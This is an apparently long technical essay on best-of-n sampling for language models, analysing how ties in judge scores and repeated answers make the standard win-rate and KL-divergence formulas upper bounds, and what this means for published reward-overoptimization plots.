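Each score occupies an interval from F⁻ to F on the line from 0 to 1, and a response's chance of beating a fresh draw is the midpoint of its score's interval, (F + F⁻)/2. Beirami and colleagues call this midpoint the calibrated reward. A policy's win rate is the average calibrated reward of the responses it returns. If a share t of base responses gets the top score, the highest midpoint is 1 − t/2, so no policy can have a higher win rate.

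The ceiling therefore depends on how often the judge gives a 5. If 60% of responses get a 5, the win rate cannot exceed 0.7, so the formula's value of 0.75 at n = 3 is already too high. If only 1% get a 5, the ceiling is 0.995. If every response gets the same mark, the win rate is 0.5 for every n.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

The counting argument for n/(n+1) needs a small change to cover ties. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses, give the first n to best-of-n, and keep the last as its opponent. We then rank all n + 1 by score, ordering tied responses at random. Every response is equally likely to come first, so the opponent comes first with probability 1/(n+1).

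Compare that ranking with the win rate, in which the opponent gets a full point for a win and half a point for a tie:

- If the opponent alone has the highest score, it comes first in the ranking and gets a full point.
- If k of the other draws share the highest score with it, it loses the ranking with probability k/(k+1), which is at least one half. It comes first with probability 1/(k+1), but gets half a point.
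- If another draw scores higher, it neither comes first nor gets any points.

In every case, the opponent's points are at least its chance of coming first. The opponent therefore averages at least 1/(n+1) points, so the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n+1). How best-of-n breaks its own ties doesn't affect this win rate, because the winning score is the same under any rule.

The same comparison gives the exact gap. Let m be the number of draws, out of all n + 1, that share the highest score. The opponent is one of them with probability m/(n+1), and it then gets 1/2 instead of 1/m. Multiplying the difference by that probability gives

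gap = average of max(m − 2, 0) / (2(n+1)).

A two-way tie for first place doesn't lower the win rate, because the half point given for a tie equals the expected score from a coin toss between the two responses. Only ties among three or more draws create the gap. For the five-point judge at n = 2, all three draws get the same score with probability 0.04, so the gap is 0.04/6, or about 0.007, as in the table.

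Beirami and colleagues use the counting argument as intuition for their Theorem 5.3 but prove it with intervals. A response whose interval runs from a to b contributes

(b^n − a^n) × (a + b)/2

to the win rate. The highest of n random points lands in that interval with probability b^n − a^n, and its average position there is above the midpoint, because its density rises from left to right. Replacing the midpoint with that average position therefore makes the contribution larger, or leaves it equal when n = 1. The larger contributions add up to the average position of the highest point on the whole line, n/(n+1). Like the proof for the KL formula, this one also works with one interval per score. The interval proof shows how much each score adds to the gap, while the counting proof needs no algebra and also covers infinitely many possible scores.

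### Bounds on the gap

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap from above by

(n−1)/2 × sum of p²,

where p is a response's base probability, or a score's when responses tie. For long texts with distinct scores this is tiny. If no response has a probability above one in a trillion, the gap at n = 1,000 is below 0.000000001. For the five-point judge at n = 16 the bound is 1.5, which is no help, since a win rate gap can never exceed one half.

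An intermediate step in their proof gives a better bound:

gap ≤ (n−1)/(2(n+1)) × average base probability of the returned score.

The final step replaces the probability that best-of-n returns a given score with n times that score's base probability, which greatly overestimates it for common scores. Without this step, the bound never exceeds half the average base probability of the returned score.

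Their lower bound counts only the loss from the top score, whose base probability is ε:

gap ≥ n/(n+1) × (1 − (1−ε)^(n+1)) − (1 − (1−ε)^n) × (1 − ε/2).

It approaches ε/2 as n grows, which is the distance between the ceiling and a win rate of 1. Here are all three bounds for the five-point judge:

| n | Lower bound | True gap | Bound from the intermediate step | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
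| 4 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.088 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 6.3 |

Ties have little effect if they are rare near the top. Jacobson and colleagues tested this on pools of 960 scored responses per prompt, from which best-of-N draws N without replacement. They measure a response by its rank from the bottom of the pool, divided by 961. Without ties, the average for best-of-N is exactly N/(N+1) for any pool size M. The N drawn responses divide the other M − N into N + 1 groups of equal average size, so on average (M−N)/(N+1) responses rank above the best draw. Its average rank from the bottom is therefore N(M+1)/(N+1), and dividing by M + 1 gives N/(N+1).

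Tied responses share the average of their places, which can lower the result but never raise it. If two responses tie for places 9 and 10, each gets 9.5. In a sample that contains both, the better of their two places is then 9.5, but it would be 10 if the tie were broken either way. In general, the maximum of several averages is never more than the average of the maximums, because the maximum is a convex function.

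The stored scores in these pools had two or three significant digits, so only 6% to 40% of the values in a pool were distinct, depending on the models used. Still, for N of 80 or more, the average place was at most about 0.001 below N/(N+1). Fifty-eight equally common scores (6% of 960) would lower the win rate by almost 0.009 at large N, so the repeated values were probably concentrated in the middle of each distribution, where best-of-N rarely selects a response.

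### Four ways to count a tie

With a pass/fail reward, how ties are counted can affect the win rate more than the number of draws does. Suppose base responses pass with probability p = 0.3. Best-of-8 then passes with probability q = 0.942 and ties with a fresh base response 32% of the time.

| A tie counts as | Base policy against itself | Best-of-8 against base policy |
|---|---|---|
| a loss | 0.21 | 0.66 |
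| half a win | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| nothing (dropped) | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| a win | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The formula gives 0.89, which matches none of these. It is an upper bound if ties count as halves or losses, and a lower bound if ties count as wins or are dropped. When ties count as wins, best-of-n loses only if the opponent alone has the highest score, which has probability at most 1/(n+1). When ties are dropped, best-of-n wins n times as often as it loses in the cases where only one of the n + 1 draws has the highest score. In all other cases the opponent cannot win outright, so best-of-n either wins or ties.

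A response's rank includes the base responses that tie with it, so the average rank is the win rate with ties counted as wins. When scores tie, this average can exceed n/(n+1), and it is not comparable to a win rate that counts each tie as half a win.

Counting ties as halves gives the result for pass/fail scores a simple meaning:

win rate = 1/2 + (q − p)/2.

Best-of-8 raises the pass rate by 64 percentage points and so raises the win rate by 32 points. Sriraman and Block point out that for binary rewards, comparing win rates is equivalent to comparing average rewards.

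All of these conventions except counting ties as wins appear in recent evaluations, though mostly for comparing different systems or testing judges. *CoArena* (2026), which rates computer-use agents, counts a tie as half a win for each side and calls this "the standard approximation." It also treats a verdict of "both unacceptable" as a tie. *IRPM* (2026) gives its reward model half credit for ties because that is the expected accuracy if a coin toss settles them. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) marks the whole item wrong if a judge gives a good and a bad response the same score. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts a tie between research agents as a win for neither. Only 4 of 168 pairs tied on one of its benchmarks and 6 of 189 on the other, so this mattered little.

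Dropping ties can remove much of the data. *Think Before You Score* (2026) excludes ties from its main results for judges of generated images. On one of its two test sets, a baseline judge tied on 56.6% of pairs and the newly trained judge on 20.7%, so the two accuracies cover quite different sets of pairs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, also drops ties, but describes the result as a best case. Counting ties in other ways reduced the measured differences between models and increased the number of judgments needed to detect them.

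Giving every tie half credit also obscures why the judge tied the responses. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes ties on pairs where people have no clear preference from ties on pairs where people agree which response is better. The judge's tie is accurate in the first case, but in the second it has missed a real difference. A better judge could improve the selection only in the second case.

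### How often real judges tie

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time, and for 99% of prompts at least two of the four responses shared the highest score.

The candidates in that experiment came from several models and system prompts, not from one base policy. A pilot with 24 prompts was closer to best-of-n because it drew four responses from one model. It used a smaller judge, and 69.4% of pairs tied. If a judge gave only two scores, that tie rate would mean that either 81% or 19% of responses got the higher score. The win rate of best-of-4 would then be 0.59 or 0.69, respectively, instead of the 0.8 given by the formula.

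Scales from 1 to 5 have the same problem when judges are generous. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had judge models rate ten responses per question on such a scale. The judges often gave high marks to a large share of the ten, and the most lenient ones consistently rated all ten equally high. Zhou and colleagues therefore report the worst, average and best performance that the tied responses allow, which can range from very poor to nearly perfect.

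Three remedies reduce ties, with mixed effects on the selection itself:

- **Averaging several scores.** *IRPM* reduced its tie rate from 8.2% to 0.47% by averaging eight scores per response. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.
- **Using the judge's probabilities.** A judge model assigns a probability to every possible mark, and the average mark under those probabilities rarely ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found this average more accurate than the single most likely mark. A finer scale also reduced ties for most other ways of choosing a whole-number mark, but not for the most likely mark, which fits the 20 values that GPT-5 used out of 101.
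- **Comparing responses in pairs.** On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. It also raised the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieved from 21% to 61%. When Landesberg compared all six pairs among four candidates, however, direct comparison did worse than separate scores for both judges tested.

A lower tie rate does not prove that selection is better. Adding a random decimal to each of the five-point judge's marks would remove all ties and raise the win rate of best-of-16 from 0.894 to 0.941 under the new scores. The responses would be no better, and their win rate under the original marks would still be 0.894.

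### When another judge decides the winner

The win-rate formula holds only if the score that selects the response also decides the comparison. This is its most important limit, and it is unrelated to ties. A reward model that ranks almost every pair the way people do can still select responses they dislike.

Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain an invented source. Human readers rank these responses below all the others, but the reward model ranks them at the top because it gives high scores to responses with sources. No scores tie, and the two rankings disagree only when exactly one of two responses has an invented source, which happens in about 2% of random pairs.

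| n | Win rate by the reward model | Win rate by human readers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.771 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.803 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.520 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.082 |

The human win rate peaks at 0.82 around n = 9 and then falls, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response with an invented source, and best-of-n returns such a response whenever there is one. At n = 256 this happens 92% of the time.

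Sriraman and Block define the pairwise error as the average disagreement between two scores on random pairs of base responses. A reversed verdict counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the scores counts as 1/2. Best-of-n selection makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, so the win rates under the two scores differ by at most n times the pairwise error. In the example, the pairwise error is 0.02, which guarantees a human win rate of at least 0.72 at n = 4. At n = 64 the lower bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

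Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate for a given pairwise error, up to constant factors, but that too large an n can severely lower the win rate. They also propose a variant that limits how strongly selection can favor rare responses, and prove that its guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

A different judge can lower the win rate but can't raise it above n/(n+1), as long as that judge also ranks responses by a consistent score and ties count as halves or losses. This bound holds for every way of selecting from the n draws, because no draw scores higher than the one the judge ranks first. For average reward, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves the corresponding result that a reward model ranking all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

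Inconsistent judgments also lower the win rate. If a human shares the reward model's preferences but picks the wrong response in 20% of comparisons, the win rate of best-of-16 falls from 0.941 to 0.765, even though the responses are the same. A low human win rate can therefore result from careless comparisons as well as poor selection.

Researchers often use separate scores for selection and evaluation deliberately, because this can expose the selector's mistakes. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 and picks the highest, taking the earliest if several tie. A different model then grades that answer against a detailed rubric. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 picked the best of four candidates, as measured by a separate reference score, only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Ties were part of the reason.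 When GPT-5 gave two responses different scores, its ranking matched the reference 67.6% of the time, but counting its ties as coin tosses lowered this to 55.2%.

The formula also assumes that the opponent is a single fresh response from the base policy. Against best-of-m from the same policy, the same counting argument gives best-of-n a win rate of n/(n+m) when scores never tie, so best-of-16 beats best-of-4 only 80% of the time. Against a different model, the win rate also depends on how good that model is.

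## Language models: what has been measured

A language model can write far more responses than anyone could list and rank, so the exact KL divergence of best-of-n usually can't be computed. Beirami and colleagues tested their estimator on the instruction-tuned, 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google.

### Gemma 2 on eight prompts

The experiments used a temperature of one, at which a model draws each token with exactly the probability it assigns. Four prompts came from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions:

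- Turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes/no question.
- Describe the function of a computer motherboard.
- What is the capital of France?
- Give three tips for staying healthy.

The other four asked for German and French translations of the sentence "I want to buy bread" and of the paper's abstract. Each prompt was run with two scores. The first was the log-likelihood, the log of the probability that Gemma itself gives to the response. The second was negative length, so that shorter responses won.

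With log-likelihood as the score, the KL formula overestimated the divergence on two of the four Alpaca prompts, even at n of about 20. The proposed estimator gave much lower values on those prompts. Beirami and colleagues explain that Gemma's responses to them vary little, and give the question about France as an example. The other prompt is probably the sentence about rain, which also has few natural answers. The paper reports similar trends with negative length as the score, and presents the translation results only as plots.

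We can work out how common the best response must be for the formula to fail this early. The table gives the part of the gap that comes from the best response alone, and the other responses can only widen the gap.

| Probability of the best response | Gap at n = 20 (nats) | Gap at n = 100 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.92 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

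At n = 20 the formula gives 2.05 nats, so an error of 0.02 would be hard to see on a plot. When responses are scored by log-likelihood, the best response is also the most likely one, so a clearly visible gap means that Gemma gives that response about 10% of the time or more. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France.

### What the curves rest on

The plots compare the estimator with an upper bound, d_n(ε), where ε is the base probability of the best possible response. That probability is not known for certain, so Beirami and colleagues bounded it using 100 samples.

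This works well for the log-likelihood score because the likeliest response in the sample can't be likelier than the best response overall. If the sample misses the best response, ε is too small and d_n(ε) is too high, but it is still an upper bound. At n = 20, 100 samples are enough to make the bound fairly tight, since a response that has a probability of 5% is missed only 0.6% of the time. At n = 1,000, 100 samples would be too few. If the best response has a probability of 1%, the formula is 1.3 nats too high, and 100 samples miss that response 37% of the time.

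When the reward is negative length, an upper bound estimated from a sample can be lower than the true divergence. Suppose the shortest response in the sample is "Paris.", which has a probability of 30%, but the model also answers "Paris" without the period 0.1% of the time. A sample of 100 responses misses the shorter answer 90% of the time. At n = 20, the resulting bound is only 0.01 nats below the true divergence. At n = 1,000, the bound is 1.20 nats, while the true divergence is at least 4.1.

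The close match between the estimator and the upper bound doesn't show how close the estimator is to the true divergence. Both use the same function, d_n, but the estimator applies it to the probability of the returned response and the bound applies it to the probability of the best one. They therefore agree automatically when best-of-n nearly always returns the best response. The KL formula is still too high on these prompts, because its values are above the upper bound and the true divergence must lie below it.

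The figure captions also list an "exact" KL divergence, but Beirami and colleagues don't explain how they obtained it for Gemma. For a prompt with few answers, a nearly exact calculation is possible under the log-likelihood score, because Gemma gives the probability of each sampled response. Suppose the probabilities of the different responses in the sample add up to 0.95. Every unseen response then has a probability of at most 0.05, so it ranks below every sampled response with a probability above 0.05. The intervals at the top of the ranking are therefore known exactly, and these are the ones that matter for best-of-n. This calculation wouldn't work for the prompt asking for three tips on staying healthy, because 100 samples would cover almost none of the probability.

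### The choice of prompts and scores

The two failures prove that the formula can be badly wrong for a real model at a small n. But Beirami and colleagues call the four Alpaca prompts "cherry picked," so we can't use them to estimate the failure rate on Alpaca, let alone on the questions that users ask.

The log-likelihood score also enlarges the gap. It gives the likeliest response the top rank, so the widest interval lies where the highest of n random points almost always falls. Suppose a model has three ways of answering the question about France, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The same three answers give very different results at n = 20, depending on their order:

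| Highest-scoring answer | True KL divergence (nats) | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest (0.7) | 0.36 | 2.05 |
| The least likely (0.1) | 1.84 | 2.05 |

In the second row, the scores rank the answers in the opposite order, from least likely at the top to most likely at the bottom. A reward model trained on human preferences could produce either order or something in between. The Gemma results with log-likelihood are therefore close to a worst case for these prompts.

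Negative length has a different problem because responses of equal length tie. These ties probably matter little for long answers. If lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 tokens, breaking ties at random lowers the divergence by less than 0.001 nats even at n = 1,000. The effect is small because best-of-n returns unusually short responses, and few responses share any one unusual length. With a standard deviation of 5 tokens, the reduction is about 0.03 nats.

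### Long answers

The probability of a response shrinks with every token, so repeats soon become too rare to matter. If a model's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, a response of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −100, or a probability of about 4 × 10^(−44). Even a million draws would almost certainly not produce that response twice. If no response is more likely than this, the published upper bound on the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is below 10^(−30) nats at n = 1,000,000.

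Answers don't need to be nearly that long. If no response near the top of the ranking has a base probability above ε, the gap is at most about (n × ε)²/24, which is less than 0.001 nats once ε is below 1/(10n). For n = 1,000, that means a log-probability below −9.2, which a response reaches after about 19 tokens at the same average. The translated abstract should easily meet this condition. Even if Gemma's average log-probability were only −0.1 per token, a 300-token translation would have a log-probability of −30. The formula is much more likely to fail for "I want to buy bread", which has only a handful of natural translations.

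The accuracy of the formula log n − (n−1)/n depends on the probability of the responses that best-of-n returns, and a prompt that usually gets a long answer can also have a common short one. Suppose a model refuses a request 30% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise writes a long answer. If the score ranks the refusal first, the true divergence at n = 64 is 1.20 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. If the score ranks it last, best-of-64 practically never returns it and the formula is almost exact. Selecting for harmlessness and selecting for helpfulness could therefore produce very different divergences on the same prompt.

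Low temperatures also make repeats more common. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of one, those probabilities become 97% and 3% at a temperature of 0.25. After 30 such choices, the most likely response has a probability of 0.002% at a temperature of one and 37% at 0.25. If that response also scores highest, the true divergence at a temperature of 0.25 and n = 100 is 0.99 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. The Gemma experiments all used a temperature of one, so they don't cover this case. Other researchers do use best-of-n at low temperatures. For example, Amini and colleagues compared it with trained models on summaries at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.

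There is little reason to measure the divergence for long, varied answers with distinct scores. Several papers, including the one by Gui and colleagues, assume the formula or its conditions instead. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) assume in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that scores are unique and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and say that this loses little generality. The assumption is reasonable for a reward model with finely graded scores, but it fails for a pass/fail grader, because no rescaling can separate two responses with the same score.

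Some plots of best-of-n's KL divergence and win rate show values calculated from the formulas instead of measured. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues used GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. They measured the KL divergence and win rate of their trained models on 512 test prompts, but for best-of-n they plotted log n − (n−1)/n and n/(n+1). The plots therefore compare the trained models with the formulas and don't test whether the formulas are right for this task.

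### Win rates when one reward model selects and judges

Jacobson and colleagues have much more data on win rates. They combined four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families) with three reward models and two sets of prompts. Each of the 24 combinations has 100 prompts with 960 scored responses per prompt, which makes 2.3 million scores across all combinations. Ties reduced the win rate below N/(N+1) by at most about 0.001 for N of 80 or more, and the average reduction over the combinations was never above 0.0003.

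The experiment used the same reward model to select responses and to judge them, so without ties even random scores would give a win rate of exactly N/(N+1). This close agreement therefore isn't evidence that people would prefer the selected responses. The experiment measures only how much ties affect the win rate, and it may overstate their effect because the scores were in a 16-bit number format that rounds off small differences.

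Jacobson and colleagues did not measure the KL divergence, but their result allows a rough estimate of how far ties could lower it. If the win rate falls short by 0.001 at N = 80 and the highest scores are about equally common, each of those scores belongs to about 1.2% of responses. With ties broken at random, the true divergence would then be about 0.04 nats below the formula's 3.39. This error is small compared with the error from repeated answers in the Gemma experiments.

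The win-rate formula gives an average over many batches, and a single batch can do better or worse. Jacobson and colleagues also tried to tell the better batches from the worse ones by estimating the rank of each batch's best response from the scores in that batch. They compared six methods and corrected each for its average error. The most accurate had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.053 for batches of 15 and 0.014 for batches of 60. Always guessing n/(n+1), without using the scores, has a typical error of 0.059 and 0.016, so the scores in a batch help little in telling whether it did better or worse than average.

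### Drift in length and a second judge

Gui and colleagues tested best-of-8 in 2024 on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. The formula gives a win rate of 8/9, or 88.9%. They count ties as wins, so the true win rate could be higher.

They plotted win rate against average response length, as a sign of how much the model's other behavior had changed. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in length, while most of the trained models they compared it with needed a larger change for a similar win rate. This is useful evidence about drift because a reader would notice a change in length, but not a KL divergence in nats. However, the small KL divergence of best-of-8, at most 1.20 nats, doesn't guarantee a small change in length. Under the bound on total variation, best-of-8 could change the frequency of any one property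 by up to 65 percentage points. If the reward model had strongly favored long answers, best-of-8 would have made the responses much longer.

In the summarization experiment by Amini and colleagues, the base policy was a language model from the open Pythia family, with 2.8 billion parameters and further training on summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model of the same size selected the best of 100 summaries, and a separate reward model with 6.9 billion parameters compared the results with ordinary summaries. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate of all the methods at every temperature.

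The formula's 99.0% for n = 100 doesn't apply here, because the model that judged the summaries was not the one that selected them. In one example that Amini and colleagues print, the judge scored the best-of-100 summary 9.18 and an ordinary one 3.08, so the two models clearly agreed in that case. But both reward models belong to the Pythia family and may make some of the same mistakes. Human judges, like those in the WebGPT experiment, are a harder test.

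## Reward overoptimization plots: the formula as a measuring scale

A reward model only approximates what people want. Selecting more strongly for its score eventually stops improving the responses and can make them worse, which researchers call *reward overoptimization*. They study it by plotting the quality of the responses against the amount of optimization, which for best-of-n they usually calculate with the KL formula.

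### The 2022 study

The best-known plots of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and most of those labels were used to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton then optimized against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

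For reinforcement learning, they tracked the KL divergence during training. For best-of-n, they calculated it from n. They wrote the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gold score of best-of-n, relative to the base policy, follows

gold score = d × (α − β·d).

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d × (α − β·log d).

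"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. It then tested the curve with n up to 60,000, or 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new scores well.

This test is valid even if the KL values are wrong. The formula depends only on n, so plotting best-of-n results against it amounts to plotting them against n on a rescaled axis. An error in the formula can't change the height of the peak or the n at which it occurs. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but for best-of-n this means only that it peaked at almost the same n.

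### Which way the error moves the curve

When the formula overestimates the KL divergence, each point is plotted at the correct height but too far to the right. Beirami and colleagues call the published curves "conservative" because best-of-n reaches each plotted score at the plotted divergence or a smaller one. The best score available within a given KL limit is therefore never worse than the plot shows.

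Past the peak, however, the same error makes best-of-n look better. If the whole falling part of the curve lies too far to the right, the plot shows a higher gold score at a given divergence than best-of-n has there. Overoptimization then appears to begin at a larger divergence than it does.

The error matters most when the plot also includes a method whose divergence was measured. Suppose 30% of base responses pass a pass/fail reward, and a trained model passes 98% of the time at a measured divergence of 2 nats. The trained model's win rate against the base policy is 0.84. Best-of-64 has a win rate of 0.85 at an actual divergence of 1.20 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats. A plot that uses the formula would wrongly show training reaching almost the same win rate with much less divergence. Even best-of-16 does better than the trained model, with a win rate of 0.848 at 1.18 nats.

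The formula can also create a flat stretch in the plot that is unrelated to the reward model's quality. With the same pass/fail reward, the true divergence rises by only 0.025 nats between n = 16 and n = 60,000, while the formula's value rises by 8.2 nats. The true divergence barely changes because best-of-16 already returns a passing response almost every time. The gold score would therefore look steady over those 8 nats, and a reader could conclude that the proxy withstands heavy optimization when hardly any further optimization took place.

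### Whether this harms the published curves

The error in the 2022 plots is probably small. The proxies gave finely graded scores, and the prompts covered a broad range of instructions, many of which call for long answers. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, any particular 27-token answer is already improbable enough to keep the gap below 0.001 nats, even at n = 60,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton print the answers selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy's top answer was "A sponge", which is short enough to be a common answer. From n = 30 on, the selected answers were full sentences, and at n = 30,000 the selected answer was a strange 25-word sentence about potholes. A common short answer that ranks below many others makes little difference to the gap. The proxy ranked "A sponge" too low, since the gold model scored it higher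 than every other selected answer except the one about potholes.

Some prompts may still have had common short answers that also scored highest. If 5% of the prompts had a true divergence of only 1 nat at n = 60,000, the average would be 9.55 nats instead of 10. This would move the last point by about 2% on the study's square-root scale.

Correcting such an error would also strengthen the study's finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert puts the ratio at roughly ten. If the true divergence of best-of-n is smaller than the formula's value, the real ratio is larger.

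Even with exact values, KL divergence would not be comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing either score. A small, well-aimed change can also shift the scores a lot while adding little divergence. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. That plot doesn't use KL divergence, so the formula's error can't affect it.

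For pass/fail rewards and prompts with few possible answers, the horizontal axis is wrong. For a given n, it puts all coding problems at the same divergence, whatever their pass rates. Labeling the axis with n would be more accurate for such tasks.

### When the win rate also comes from a formula

Some plots take the win rate from its formula too, as Amini and colleagues did for best-of-n in their experiment with movie reviews. Both coordinates are then too high if draws can tie. Here are the values for the pass/fail reward with a 30% pass rate:

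| n | True KL divergence (nats) | True win rate | KL formula (nats) | Win-rate formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.449 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 1.204 | 0.889 |
| 16 | 1.179 | 0.848 | 1.835 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 1.204 | 0.850 | 3.175 | 0.985 |

The last two columns trace out the same curve for every task. Solving w = n/(n+1) for n and putting the result into the KL formula gives

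KL divergence = log( w/(1−w) ) + 1/w − 2,

where w is the win rate. This is the exact curve for scores that never tie. It contains no information about the model, the prompts or the reward, and would look the same if nobody had run an experiment.

The two errors partly cancel out. At 1.20 nats, this curve gives a win rate of 0.889, while best-of-n with the pass/fail reward reaches 0.85. Using both formulas makes best-of-n look somewhat better than it is here, while using only the KL formula greatly overstates the KL divergence it needs to reach its win rate.

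Best-of-n can lie slightly above the curve for scores without ties, contrary to a conjecture by Beirami and colleagues. Suppose the worst answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven better ones, all with different scores, have a probability of 0.1 each. At n = 2, the true divergence is 0.175 nats and the true win rate is 0.661, while the curve gives only 0.658 at that divergence. Ties lower the divergence in this example mostly through the worst answer, and this reduces the win rate very little. A plot based on both formulas therefore doesn't always make best-of-n look better than it is.

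### What later work kept and changed

The models in the 2022 study belonged to the GPT-3 family, so its fitted coefficients are now mainly of historical interest, but its method is still in use. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) again used a gold reward model in place of people, this time one with 70 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts and kept the KL formula and the idea that the gold score first rises with the square root of the divergence.

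They also explain the square root. In a simplified model where gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that a policy with KL divergence K can raise the average gold score by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.61 nats, so its limit is 2.69σ. It comes close to this limit if it selects by the gold score itself, raising the average by 2.51σ.

Aouad and colleagues mainly add a rule for the effect of the amount of training data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean rule. The maximum gain from optimizing against a proxy trained on M comparisons grows roughly with the square root of log M. Optimizing much beyond log M nats therefore brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score over all values of n. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in ten settings.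 For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker there. Each result is a maximum over n, so an error in the KL formula wouldn't affect it.

The formula causes a small mismatch when they compare best-of-n with a second method, which reweights the responses by exp(β × score). They calculate its divergence on the pool of 8,192 responses, as if no others were possible. With a very large β, the second method always returns the top response in the pool, and its divergence is log 8,192, or 9.01 nats. Best-of-8,192 on the same pool returns the same response, but the formula gives 8.01 nats because it describes the best of 8,192 *new* draws. The two methods would have the same score but divergences one nat apart, even without ties.

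In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The gold score leveled off after its peak instead of collapsing, although the proxy score kept rising. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty, and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a larger decline. The 2022 study used no such penalty in most of its reinforcement learning runs, so the two results don't contradict each other.

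The average gold score under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows, contrary to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, which states that it does so at most once whatever the gold score is. Suppose the gold score is 1 for responses with a proxy rank between 0.5 and 0.9 and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Its average rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.07 at n = 30, and climbs to 0.99 at n = 5,000. The theorem does hold if the gold score changes direction at most once from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top. Otherwise, the average may decline at moderate n and rise again with more draws.

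### Equality or upper bound

Papers still differ in how they state the formula, even after proofs that it is only an upper bound. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) writes it as an equality and uses it to plot gold scores for several reward models on 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues also write an equals sign, but call the result the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate", which is a fair description because the formula rescales n. Wang, Du and colleagues say the divergence is "at most" the formula's value.

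| Study | Largest n | Formula's value (nats) | Stated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | 60,000 | 10.0 | equality |
| Duan and colleagues | 405 | 5.0 | equality |
| Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 | 8.0 | equality |
| Wang, Du and colleagues | 256 | 4.5 | upper bound |

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also state the formula as an upper bound, which is all that their proof needs.

Treating the formula as exact does little harm in the plots by Duan and colleagues, which compare reward models at the same n. The formula gives them all the same horizontal position, so the ranking of their gold scores at each n is correct. The plots can't show whether one reward model moves the output further from the base model than another does.

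## Sampling until a score threshold is met, and other selection rules: win rate for a given divergence

Best-of-n usually achieves a high win rate for a given KL divergence. We can judge how high by comparing it with other selection rules and with the best trade-off that any policy can reach. One natural alternative is to keep sampling until a response reaches a chosen score, then return that response. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat", but we call it *threshold sampling*.

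### Threshold sampling

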